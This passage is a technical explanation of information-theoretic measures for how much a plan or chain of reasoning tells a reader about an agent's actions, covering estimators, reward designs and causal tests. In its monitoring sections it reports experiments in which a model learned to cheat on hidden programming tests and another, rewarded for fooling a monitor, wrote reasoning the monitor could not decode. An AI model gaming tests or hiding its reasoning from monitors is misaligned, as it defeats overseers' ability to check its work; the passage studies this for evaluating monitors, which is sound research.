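Suppose the planner writes four plans for a ticket, three of them "A first" and one "B first", and the executor follows each one. The run that opened B had probability 0.98 under its own plan and 0.05 under each of the others, an average of 0.2825 over the four plans, so it scores ln(0.98/0.2825) = 1.24 nats. Each run that opened A had probability 0.91 under the three "A first" plans and 0.01 under the "B first" plan, an average of 0.685, so it scores ln(0.91/0.685) = 0.28 nats.

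These scores can't exceed $\ln K$, because the average includes the run's own plan and so can't be smaller than $\pi(a_i\mid x,p_i)/K$. The limit is 1.39 nats for four siblings and 2.77 for 16. On average, the estimate also falls short of the true mutual information, as Anwar and colleagues show by relating it to InfoNCE, an established method of estimating mutual information by contrasting matched pairs with mismatched ones. The shortfall is large for small groups. With the 90/10 planner, 66% of groups of four contain only one kind of plan, so every run in them scores zero. Averaged over all groups, the estimate is 0.15 nats, compared with a true value of 0.22.

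The ceiling is a bigger problem for long trajectories. A plan that dictated 30 independent choices between two equally likely options would carry 20.8 nats, but an estimate using 16 siblings could reach at most 2.77. Small differences between plans also add up over many steps, until each run is far less probable under any sibling's plan than under its own. Nearly every run then scores close to $\ln K$. These scores show that each run can be matched to its plan, but they no longer distinguish plans that determine much of the executor's behavior from plans that determine little.

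Anwar and colleagues divide each score by the length of the output so that training doesn't favour long answers. The result is no longer strictly an estimate of mutual information. For one model trained on mathematics problems, the average was −0.116 nats per token, although mutual information can't be negative. Dividing by length can make the average negative because a negative score on a short answer then outweighs a positive score on a long one. These scores are better for comparing similar outputs than for measuring how much information a plan carries.

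### Information about the property that matters

A supervisor rarely needs to predict every action. They usually want to know something narrower, such as whether the agent will issue a refund or delete a file. Call this property $Y$, and suppose the task and the actions determine it, perhaps with some noise. Anwar and colleagues prove a decomposition for reasoning and outputs that, for plans and actions, reads

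$$I(\text{plan};\text{actions}\mid\text{task})=I(\text{plan};Y\mid\text{task})+I(\text{plan};\text{actions}\mid Y,\text{task})$$

The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is information about everything else in the actions. Neither can be negative, so a plan that gives no information about the actions gives none about the property. But a plan can be very informative about the actions and still give no information about the property. Suppose arbitrary plans determine which record the support agent opens first, and the agent refunds one customer in five whichever record it opens. The plan then gives 0.52 nats of information about the actions and none about the refund. Positive mutual information between plans and actions is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reader to learn about the property from the plan.

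Anwar and colleagues also relate this information to accuracy. They compare an ideal reader who sees the reasoning and the prompt with an ideal reader who sees only the prompt. The first is more accurate by some amount $\delta$, which satisfies

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;\text{reasoning}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

The upper limit is loose. With the 90/10 planner, if the property is whether the executor opens A, the best guess without the plan is always yes, which is right 82.0% of the time. A reader of the plan guesses yes after "A first" and no after "B first", and is right 91.8% of the time. The improvement is about 10 percentage points, but the plan carries 0.19 nats about this property, so the formula would allow 62. There may be no improvement at all. If the planner alternates between "A first" and the generic plan, the plan changes how confident the reader should be, but opening A is the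 best guess in both cases.

One of Anwar and colleagues' experiments shows why the comparison with a reader of the prompt alone is needed. They trained a model to write short programs that had to pass two visible tests. The model learned to cheat by writing programs that passed those tests but failed a hidden third one, which it did in about 96% of cases. A monitor, a second model that read only the prompt and the reasoning, was right 92% of the time about whether a program cheated. A monitor that always answered "cheating" would have been right about 96% of the time, so the 92% accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning was informative. The mutual information estimate was only 0.002 nats per token.

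The estimate does track a monitor's accuracy on some tasks, but it is not a reliable stand-in for it. When the researchers also rewarded models for avoiding the monitor's suspicion, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together during training on the programming task and on a mathematics task, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. On a third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, the correlation was −0.10.

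### Readers of limited ability

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why real supervisors fall short of the ideal reader. A supervisor may misjudge what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning (the information gap), or may predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it has the property in question (elicitation error). Their bound on how far a real supervisor's predictions can differ from the ideal ones adds these two errors together.

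The information gap can be very large even when mutual information is high, because the calculation uses the acting model's own probabilities. In one run, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for solving equations while making a monitor expect a wrong answer, and added mutual information to the reward. The model began writing reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. This run had by far the highest mutual information estimate of its group, although the model became much worse at the equations. Anwar and colleagues suggest using the monitor's probabilities instead, since reading reasoning it can't decode would not raise the probability it assigns to the output.

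Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the reader's limits into the definition. It starts from a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. In the version that Anwar and colleagues give, it is the best average loss achievable in that set without the text, minus the best achievable with it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Y;\text{text}\mid\text{task})=\inf_{h\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,h(\text{task}))\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,h(\text{task},\text{text}))\big]$$

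If the loss $\ell$ is the negative log-probability that the reader gave to what happened, and $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal V$, the two can differ a lot. For example, the plan "open the record whose number is the larger prime factor of 8,633" is as informative as "open record 97" to a reader who can factor numbers, but has almost no usable information for a reader who can't. Rewriting the plan as "open record 97" makes the information usable without increasing the plan's mutual information with the actions.

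Computation can increase usable information, although it can never increase ordinary mutual information. This matters when deciding whether a supervisor should read plans at all. The full log of an agent's actions contains everything an ideal reader needs to determine the property being monitored, but a limited reader may predict that property better from a short, explicit text. Anwar and colleagues make this argument to explain why monitors that read a model's reasoning sometimes outperform monitors that read its output.

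Usable information can also be positive when the planner always writes the same plan for a given task. In the earlier example, half the tickets concern A and half concern B. The planner always names the relevant record, which the executor would have opened 95% of the time anyway. Given the ticket, the mutual information between plan and action is zero. But suppose the supervisor can't tell from the ticket which record is relevant. Without the plan, they can do no better than assign each record 50%, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. With the plan, they can assign the named record 95%, which reduces the average loss to 0.20 nats. The plan's usable information is the difference, 0.49 nats. Pooling the tickets gave the same figure, which correctly measures what this supervisor learns from the plan, although it was misleading as evidence that the plan influenced the executor.

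The set $\mathcal V$ is hard to specify for a person. In practice, a researcher would probably ask supervisors, or a model of similar ability, to assign probabilities to the executor's actions with and without the plan, and compare the losses. The difference in loss measures how much the plan improved those readers' predictions, and it equals usable information only if those predictions were the best they could make.

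### Whether the plan depends on the task

All of these measures need an executor, or at least its actions. The mutual information between task and plan needs only the planner:

$$I(\text{task};\text{plan})=H(\text{plan})-H(\text{plan}\mid\text{task})$$

The mutual information between tasks and plans is high if a reader can work out from a plan which task it was written for. It is zero if the planner writes the same plan for every task. It is also zero if the planner varies the wording of that plan, as long as no wording is more likely for one task than for another.

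Plans usually mix general and specific content. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, separate the two in a study of models that learn to craft items from ingredients. Planning patterns are general methods, such as backtracking or checking which ingredients are missing. Planning knowledge is specific, such as the rule that Crystalgrain and Glowfern make Quartz Solution. In these terms, a generic plan is a planning pattern with no planning knowledge. Men and colleagues argue that a task constrains the knowledge much more tightly than the pattern, so the task must have higher mutual information with the knowledge than with the pattern. They derive this from the definitions, without estimating the mutual information.

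Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, developed a way to estimate this kind of mutual information during training. They applied it to the reasoning that agents write before each action, and not to plans handed to an executor. Their procedure, in-batch cross-scoring, reverses the roles in the sibling comparison. Anwar and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and exchange the reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the reasoning fixed and exchange the prompt:

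1. Take a batch of $N$ prompts and several pieces of reasoning for each.
2. For each piece of reasoning, calculate its log-probability under the prompt that produced it.
3. Calculate its probability under every prompt in the batch, average these, and take the logarithm.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first, divide by the number of tokens, and average over the batch.

To apply the calculation to plans, suppose that two of four tickets need record A and two need record B. The planner names the right record with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Averaged over the four tickets, each plan has a probability of 0.5. A correct plan scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats and a wrong one scores ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so the average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. The generic plan scores zero because it has the same probability under every ticket. A planner that chooses a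 record arbitrarily, ignoring the ticket, also scores zero, so this test detects a kind of empty plan that scores extremely well on the other two measures.

As with likelihood gain, dividing by length can hide a decisive detail. A clear plan with several standard steps would therefore look more generic than a terse plan with the same specific content.

Retrieval accuracy, a simpler score based on the same probabilities, is the share of texts that are more probable under their own prompt than under any other prompt in the batch. If the texts don't depend on the prompts, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for the batches of eight that Wang and colleagues mostly used in training. The score also depends on how similar the tasks are. In the four-ticket example, each plan is equally probable under two tickets, so retrieval accuracy can't exceed 50% even with a perfect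 planner.

### Template collapse

A common way to check that a model's reasoning hasn't become repetitive is to track its entropy. Wang and colleagues point out that this misses an important failure, because the total entropy of the reasoning has two parts: mutual information with the input, and the entropy that remains once the input is known. Entropy metrics usually track the second part. It can stay high while the first falls to zero. The two parts give four regimes, which apply naturally to planners:

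| Regime | Varies for the same task | Depends on the task | What a planner would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Yes | Yes | Several different plans for each ticket, all fitted to it |
| Template collapse | Yes | No | Varied wording that would suit any ticket |
| Compressed reasoning | No | Yes | The same well-fitted plan each time a ticket comes up |
| Low-entropy collapse | No | No | One generic plan for every ticket |

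The third row shows a tension between the two mutual informations. The plan's entropy given the task is also the upper limit on the mutual information between plan and actions given the task. A planner in the compressed regime can have the highest possible dependence on the task, in which case this entropy is zero and so is the mutual information between plan and actions given the task.

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found template collapse when they trained small agents, mainly the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning. The tasks included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), navigation on slippery ice, and arithmetic. Without countermeasures, retrieval accuracy fell early in training, before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. Across training runs with different settings, the best of their mutual information scores had a rank correlation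 of +0.39 with task success. For entropy, it was between −0.11 and −0.14. A drop in dependence on the input is therefore a better warning sign than a drop in entropy, although a correlation of 0.39 is modest and leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

Wang and colleagues explain the collapse as a problem of signal and noise. In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at each prompt and learns from the differences in reward between them, so it learns little when all the attempts get about the same reward. Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output, neither of which depends on how well an attempt did. When the reward differences are small, the penalty and bonus dominate the update and push the reasoning towards text that is fluent and varied but fits any prompt. Wang and colleagues also prove that if a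 share $\alpha$ of the reasoning comes from a template unrelated to the input, the mutual information falls to at most $1-\alpha$ of its previous value. A planner that starts writing the same generic plan 40% of the time therefore keeps at most 60% of its earlier score.

Measurements during training support this account. When the researchers sorted prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts, reward's contribution to the update grew with that variation, while the contribution from the other two pressures stayed flat. They then ranked the Sokoban prompts from most to least varied rewards, split them into quarters, and trained a separate copy of the model on each quarter. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, in that order, and the mutual information score fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

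To fix this, Wang and colleagues rank the prompts by the variance of their rewards before each update and keep only the top ones, typically enough to account for 90% of the total variance. With Qwen2.5-3B and a standard training algorithm, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The filter helps less when rewards vary by similar amounts on all prompts, because it then discards prompts almost at random. In one such setting on the ice task, it lowered success by five percentage points.

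A comparison of other filters on Sokoban shows that reasoning that depends more on the input does not always lead to more success. The unfiltered model reached 17% success with a retrieval accuracy of 0.54. Filtering by the length of the reasoning raised retrieval accuracy to 0.91, but success was 16% and training still broke down. A stricter filter on reward variance gave the highest success rate in the comparison, 45%, with a retrieval accuracy of only 0.36.

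### Empty plans that fit the task

A generic plan can pass the retrieval test if it quotes the task. "Look up the relevant record for Ms Ortega's order 4417, then resolve the problem" fits only one ticket in the batch, so its retrieval accuracy would be close to 100% even though its advice is still generic. Removing names and numbers before scoring would help, but it would also remove the record's name from "A first", and that name is the whole content of the plan.

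A restating plan can pass without quoting anything, as long as the executor's default behaviour varies between tasks. Suppose again that, without a plan, the executor opens A with 95% probability on half the tickets and B with 95% probability on the other half. A planner that names the executor's usual choice writes "A first" for the first half and "B first" for the second. The plan then carries 0.69 nats of information about the task, the maximum for two equally common plans. But even if the executor always obeys, the likelihood gain is only −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats, because the executor would probably have made the same choice without the plan.

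Arbitrary plans can also score above zero on all three measures if the planner imitates the executor on each ticket, naming the executor's usual record 95% of the time and the other record 5% of the time. These plans share 0.49 nats of information with the task. If the executor always obeys, they also share 0.20 nats with the actions given the task, and the expected likelihood gain is 0.20 nats too. Yet on every ticket the executor opens each record exactly as often as it would with no planner. This could happen without any intent to game the scores. When one model fills both roles, as in Lu and colleagues' PilotRL, the planner may write down a sample of what it would have done as the executor.

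## Information gain of single reasoning steps

The measures so far give a whole plan one score, even though a single line may account for nearly all of the plan's effect on the executor. Step-level information gain divides the score among the steps. Researchers mostly apply it to the reasoning a model writes before an answer, but the calculation is the same for a written plan. *CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate phones, credits the idea to *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024).

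### One step at a time

Cut the text into steps $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and choose a target, such as an answer or an action. Let $\ell_k$ be the log-probability of the target given the task and the first $k$ steps, so that $\ell_0$ is its log-probability given the task alone. The credit for a step is the rise it brings:

$$c_k=\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}$$

When we add up the credits, every intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the total rise:

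$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k=(\ell_1-\ell_0)+(\ell_2-\ell_1)+\dots+(\ell_K-\ell_{K-1})=\ell_K-\ell_0$$

If the target is what the executor did, this total is the likelihood gain of the whole plan.

Suppose the support agent gets a ticket about a disputed charge, along with a four-step plan. The target is opening record B, which has a default probability of 0.10. The probabilities are invented.

| Plan step | Probability of opening B after it | Credit (nats) |
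|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer disputes a charge to the card ending 4417. | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2. Only record B lists the card ending 4417. | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 3. No other record lists that card. | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4. Open record B first. | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The credits add up to 2.28 nats, the same gain as the one-line plan "B first".

Reordering the steps changes their individual credits, but not the total if the final probability stays the same. Steps 2 and 3 have the same content, so whichever comes first gets 1.79 nats and the other gets nothing. Steps 1 and 2 are useful only together, so whichever comes second gets the 1.79 nats. If step 4 moves to the front, it gets all 2.28 nats and the evidence for it gets none.

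A fairer division would average each step's credit over all 24 orders of the four steps. Step 1 would then get about 0.45 nats, steps 2 and 3 about 0.15 each, and step 4 about 1.54. But a ten-step plan has 3.6 million possible orders, and most of them wouldn't make sense as a plan.

Credit also depends on where the researcher cuts the text. Merging steps 1 and 2, for example, would make it unnecessary to decide which one gets credit for the 1.79 nats. Plans usually have numbered items, but free-flowing reasoning doesn't. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cut it about every 350 tokens, moving each cut to the next line break. When they used the credits to train a model to reason more briefly, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 86.5% with 350-token steps and 83.6% with 150-token steps.

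### The correct answer or the actual action

The target can be a known correct answer or the action the executor took. The two are easy to confuse, but the same plan can score very differently on them.

Suppose the ticket's answer is in record A, so the plan in the table is mistaken, but the executor follows it and opens B. If the target is the executor's action, the credits are those in the table and total +2.28 nats. If the target is the correct action, opening A, suppose its probability is 0.85 by default, 0.37 after step 2 and 0.01 after step 4. The credits are then 0, −0.83, 0 and −3.61, which total −4.44 nats. The plan is very informative about the executor's action even though it led the executor to the wrong record.

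Most published methods use the correct answer because they are meant to reward good reasoning during training. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rules out using the model's own answer, because the score would then measure the model's consistency with its own prediction instead of its progress towards the right answer. That is a good reason not to train a model on such a score, but a measure of how well a plan predicts an executor's actions should capture the consistency between the plan and those actions.

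Predicting the executor's action instead of a reference answer lets researchers apply the method to tasks that nobody has solved. They also don't need to list equivalent forms of the answer, such as 1.6 and 8/5. Wang and colleagues found that using up to five such forms per problem, and scoring the most probable one, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 60.5% to 61.4%.

With this target, the total is a likelihood gain, so its average can't be negative, but the average credit of a single step can be. If a plan first mentions a reason to prefer A and then explains why B is the right choice, the first part lowers the probability of B, the action the executor will eventually take.

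An executor usually takes many actions, and each plan step can affect any of them. With $p_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ steps of the plan, the likelihood gain of a trajectory becomes a double sum:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\ln\pi(a_t\mid h_t,p_{1:k})-\ln\pi(a_t\mid h_t,p_{1:k-1})\big]$$

For the median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's logs, with six planned steps and 59 actions, this gives 354 credits from seven scorings of the transcript. A researcher could then check whether the step "run the tests" made the test command more likely or affected something else. The main risk comes from having to score the executor with unfinished plans. A plan that breaks off after "find the bug" may look like an instruction to stop there, and the next step would then get credit for correcting that impression.

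### Rewarding reasoning by the answer's log-probability

The simplest training reward of this kind scores the whole chain of reasoning, rather than each step, by $\ell_K$, the log-probability of the reference answer given that chain. Training usually compares several chains written for the same prompt, and $\ell_0$ is the same for all of them, so subtracting it would make no difference.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared this log-probability reward with several alternatives, including the plain probability of the answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, these two rewards did about equally well, and both slightly outperformed an ordinary reward for correct answers when the model always chose its most probable next token. On long answers, such as proofs, only the log-probability reward worked.

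The probability of a long text is tiny. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.80, and better reasoning raises that to 0.85, the probability of the whole answer is still below one in ten million. A reward equal to this probability therefore hardly changes, while the log-probability rises by 6.1 nats.

But a higher log-probability didn't always mean the model was reasoning usefully. The log-probability reward at first shortened the reasoning chains in every setting. They recovered their length on mathematics problems with short answers, but stayed very short on long-form answers, where the model did about as well as one trained to answer without reasoning.

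### The best-so-far rule

If a reward for single steps counted only rises in log-probability and ignored falls, a model could exploit it by casting doubt on the right answer and then removing the doubt. Suppose that, after step 2 in the example, the model writes that record B may be out of date, which lowers the probability of opening B from 0.60 to 0.30. The next step withdraws the suggestion, and the probability returns to 0.60. This withdrawal earns 0.69 nats even though the two steps together leave the probability unchanged, and the model could repeat them indefinitely.

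Wang and colleagues prevent this in their method, marginal information gain (MIG), by giving credit only when a step takes the log-probability above its highest level so far:

$$g_k=\max\Big(0,\;\ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

These credits also telescope. Each new record adds its distance from the old one, so the sum is the highest level reached minus the starting level:

$$g_1+g_2+\dots+g_K=\max(\ell_0,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K)-\ell_0$$

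A detour that never raises the probability above its previous best therefore gets no credit, however long it is. But the rule also ignores a drop at the end, which is a weakness. If the plan replaced step 4 with "on reflection, open A", and the probability of opening B dropped to 0.02, the plain credits would total −1.61 nats, but the best-so-far credits would still total 1.79. Longer chains also have more chances to reach a new best by luck, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

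To check that $\ell_k$ measures progress, they took 225 points partway through a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. From each point, they had the model continue 32 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. The log-probability of the answer had a rank correlation of 0.62 with this success rate, compared with 0.25 for the position of the step in the chain. They also compared ways of combining the levels into one score for each of the 84 complete chains. The correlation was 0.83 for the final level alone, 0.67 for both the best-so-far total and the plain total, $\ell_K-\ell_0$, and 0.41 for a clipped version of the step differences. The best-so-far rule is useful protection against padding, but these results don't show that it measures progress better than the plain total.

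In training, step credits work better as a supplement to a reward for correct answers than as a replacement. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways and averaged its accuracy over four text benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1% |
| Log-probability of the answer after the whole chain | 60.5% |
| Best-so-far credits and a format check | 63.0% |
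| Correct answers and a format check | 63.9% |
| Full method: all three rewards, plus further training on correct solutions | 65.1% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with SWAP, their method for shortening reasoning, which uses the same best-so-far rule. Training on step rewards alone lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 47.7% to 45.4%. Training on both step rewards and a reward for correct answers raised it to 53.4% and reduced the average length from 9,775 tokens to 3,486.

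SWAP also uses the plain credits to decide which steps to shorten. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response to the same problem, SWAP penalizes it and assigns most of the penalty to the steps that add little. Dividing the penalty evenly gave the same average accuracy but longer responses, at 4,676 tokens, so the step credits shortened responses without improving accuracy. The original model's responses had much to cut, as only 4% of their steps gained more than 0.5 nats per answer token. Longer chains had a smaller share of these steps.

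### Baselines other than the previous step

The credit $c_k$ compares a step with the text just before it. Two other methods change that baseline.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train a model on ordinary documents by having it write a thought before it predicts the next token. The target is neither a correct answer nor an executor's action but the token that the document's author actually wrote. The reward is a log-ratio for the whole thought $c$:

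$$r(c)=\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\ln \bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the current model. The baseline $\bar p_\phi$ is an older, smoothed copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. After each update, each of the copy's parameters becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would become too different from the current model, while a copy that always matched it would push the ratio towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

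This training raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary training on the same text gave an average of 30.9%.

The ratio is flawed as a measurement because its two terms come from different models. Suppose the older copy gives the next token a probability of 0.10, and the current model gives it 0.15 without a thought and 0.30 with one. The reward is 1.10 nats, but only 0.69 of it comes from the thought, and the other 0.41 comes from the difference between the models. This does no harm in training, because that difference is the same for every thought written at the same point in a document. But someone measuring a plan should use the same executor for both terms.

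Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, keep the same model and change the text. They train a model to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia, and they want to reward each search for what it found. For search $t$, they compare the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the real documents with its average after documents retrieved for other questions:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\ln\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{\text{real}})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{\text{rand},j})$$

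The context $C_t$ contains everything up to and including search $t$. Each search has three random versions of this context, which replace only that search's documents and the model's summary of them. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% accuracy across seven benchmarks with this reward and 40.3% without it.

The choice of baseline mattered a lot. Using the worst-ranked documents for the same query reduced the average to 41.4%, probably because they were still partly relevant. Deleting the documents reduced it to 40.3%, no better than having no search reward. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between the two contexts. The choice of placeholder made little difference in Kong and colleagues' InfoPO, but there the placeholder replaced a user's reply, which is usually much shorter than three encyclopedia passages.

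Each search has its own baseline, so these credits don't telescope. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the question is who was the father of the father of experimental psychology, and the correct answer is Maximilian Wundt.

| Search | Log-probability with random documents | With real documents | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "father of modern experimental psychology" | −3.59 | −2.07 | 1.52 |
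| "Wilhelm Wundt father" | −1.15 | −0.41 | 0.74 |

The credits add up to 2.26 nats per answer token, but the log-probability rose by 3.18 between the first baseline and the end. The missing 0.92 is the rise from −2.07 to −1.15, which occurred even when the second search returned random documents. It presumably came from the model's reasoning and the wording of the second query, which stayed in place. Excluding them makes sense for judging what a search found, but a measure of the whole plan should include them.

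A good search can also get a negative credit. In one example, the model could already answer without searching that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. The documents it found also mentioned 1887, which left the model slightly less confident than random documents did, so the search scored −0.24. To limit such errors, Liang and colleagues treat any credit between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero.

### Credits for phone actions

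CoME comes closest to measuring a plan, because its target is an action and one of its steps is a short plan. Before each tap or keystroke, the agent describes the screen, plans the next subtask and states its decision in words. It then writes the function call that carries out the action. Liu and colleagues give each of the first three stages a credit:

$$\mathrm{IG}(T_e)=\ln\frac{p(\text{correct call}\mid X,T_{0:e})}{p(\text{correct call}\mid X,T_{0:e-1})}$$

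$X$ stands for the instruction, the screen and the earlier actions, and $T_{0:e}$ for the reasoning up to stage $e$. The target is the call that the dataset labels as correct, so the score measures whether the reasoning leads to the right action. If the target were the agent's own call, the score would measure whether the reasoning predicts the agent's behaviour.

The probabilities come from separate reward models, which Liu and colleagues train to predict the correct call from partial reasoning. This training helped only slightly. Reward accuracy was 82.24% for an untrained model and 84.68% for the trained ones, and the resulting agents chose the correct action in 66.64% of cases with the untrained model and 66.98% with the trained ones. These results are encouraging for scoring plans with an off-the-shelf model.

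The size of the credits still depends on the scoring model. When a 72-billion-parameter model replaced the usual 7-billion one, the gap in total credit between good and bad chains shrank from 0.98 to 0.84 nats. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the larger model fitting the data better, which leaves smaller differences between stages.

They use the credits to pick pairs of reasoning chains, then train the agent to prefer the better chain in each pair. Where possible, the preferred chain leads to the correct action and has a positive credit at every stage. On two sets of phone tasks, agents trained this way chose the correct action 67.0% and 72.6% of the time. Similar training with rule-based rewards, which don't assess the intermediate stages, gave 65.4% and 70.2%.

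### Repeats, stated actions and delayed pay-offs

The four-step plan contains a repeat (step 3), a step that states the action outright (step 4) and a necessary step that helps only later (step 1). The table shows the score each method would give each step, with opening B as the target. The table leaves out length penalties and rescaling, and it assumes that random text has no effect and that RLP's two models are identical.

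| Method | Repeat | States the action | Pays off later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or best-so-far credit | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| MIG, as used in training | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| RLP | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| SWAP, as used in training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.28 |
| IG-Search | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIG calculates a credit for each step but rewards the whole chain by the total, so a repeated step in a good chain gets the same reward as the original. RLP has the same result because it scores the whole thought at once. SWAP gives each step its own credit plus the credits of all later steps. IG-Search gives step 4 no credit because 0.49 falls just inside the range it treats as zero. Steps 1 and 3 have no positive credit, so CoME would reject the whole plan if another correct plan had positive credit at every step.

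**Repeats.** The repeat gets zero only if it leaves the probability unchanged.

Repetition often makes a model more confident. Both Wundt searches found the name Maximilian Wundt, yet the second earned 0.74 nats. Under plain or best-so-far credit, it would have earned 1.66 nats, more than the 1.52 for the first. Across many questions, though, repeats earn less. On questions that need only one fact, Liang and colleagues' trained model averaged 1.18 nats for its first search and 0.24 for its second. On questions that need several facts, its first three searches averaged 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31 nats.

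A step that names the action gets all the credit that earlier steps haven't already received, so "open record B first" at the start of a plan would get the full 2.28 nats even with no evidence to support it. This is the right result if the aim is to predict the executor, because a plan is meant to name actions, but it is a problem if the aim is to reward sound reasoning. A lucky guess gets as much credit as a derivation, and training can teach a model to copy answers into its reasoning. Wang and colleagues likewise note that a mathematically invalid step gets credit if it makes the reference answer more likely.

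CoME's figures suggest that much of the signal comes from such steps. On one of its two datasets, the average credit was 0.09 in preferred chains and 0.08 in rejected chains for the screen description, 0.11 and −0.13 for the subtask plan, and 0.07 and −0.43 for the stated decision. About two thirds of the total gap came from the stated decision, which names the action. However, Liu and colleagues used the same credits to choose the chains, which probably exaggerates the gap.

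Necessary early steps are the hardest case for step credits. One of Wang and colleagues' test problems asks for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. A solution has to compute the inner sum, 220, before it can reach the final answer, 284. But writing down 220 may well make a model more likely to give it as the answer, and the step would then get a negative credit. A model trained only on correct answers did stop at 220.

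SWAP's backward sum gives step 1 of the support plan the full 2.28 nats, but it would give an irrelevant opening sentence the same score. Its length penalty, in contrast, gives the necessary clue in step 1 too little credit. The penalty's weights are proportional to $e^{-c_k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly they favour steps with higher $c_k$. With $\tau=1$, the necessary clue in step 1 and the redundant repeat in step 3 would each receive 36% of the penalty, while step 4 would receive 22% and step 2 only 6%.

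Running several continuations from each point, as Wang and colleagues did with 32, gets around this, because a model that has correctly found 220 is more likely to finish the problem even if 284 doesn't yet look like the answer. For a plan, the equivalent is to let the executor continue from each partial plan and count how often it ends up taking the target action. This requires generating new runs at every step, whereas all the credits above only require scoring existing text.

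## Removing, swapping and editing the plan

A plan can predict an executor's actions without influencing them. This is most likely when the same model writes the plan and carries it out, because something in a ticket may lead it both to write "B first" and to open record B. To test for influence, a researcher has to remove the plan, swap it for another or edit part of it, and then check whether the actions change.

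### Messages with no effect

Researchers who train artificial agents to communicate have run into the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small neural networks to play one-round games. Both players saw the payoffs, which changed from game to game, then exchanged one-symbol messages and chose their actions at the same time. After training, the agents seemed to have learned to announce their intentions. The mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was 0.20 in games with two actions per player and 0.51 in games with four.

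The announcements had almost no effect on the other player. In 1,000 test games of each size, Lowe and colleagues substituted every possible message and recalculated the other player's action probabilities. The message made practically no difference in 89% of the two-action games and 98% of the four-action games. They also trained agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it reached the other player. The messages these agents sent were just as informative about the sender's own actions, at 0.20 and 0.49.

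The messages matched the actions because each agent computed both from the same hidden layers. To choose good actions, those layers have to sort games by the action they call for, and any message computed from the same layers tends to reflect that sorting. Even when the researchers left the message output untrained, the mutual information was 0.17 and 0.43. When they gave messages and actions separate networks, it fell to 0.03 and 0.12. A language model that writes a plan and then acts on it also uses the same weights for both, so similar accidental matches are possible, although results from such tiny networks can't establish how common they are.

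Lowe and colleagues define positive signalling as sending messages that are related to what the sender sees or does, and positive listening as the receiver changing what it does because of a message. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, concludes that positive signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even a very informative message. The review treats causal influence on the receiver as the deciding test.

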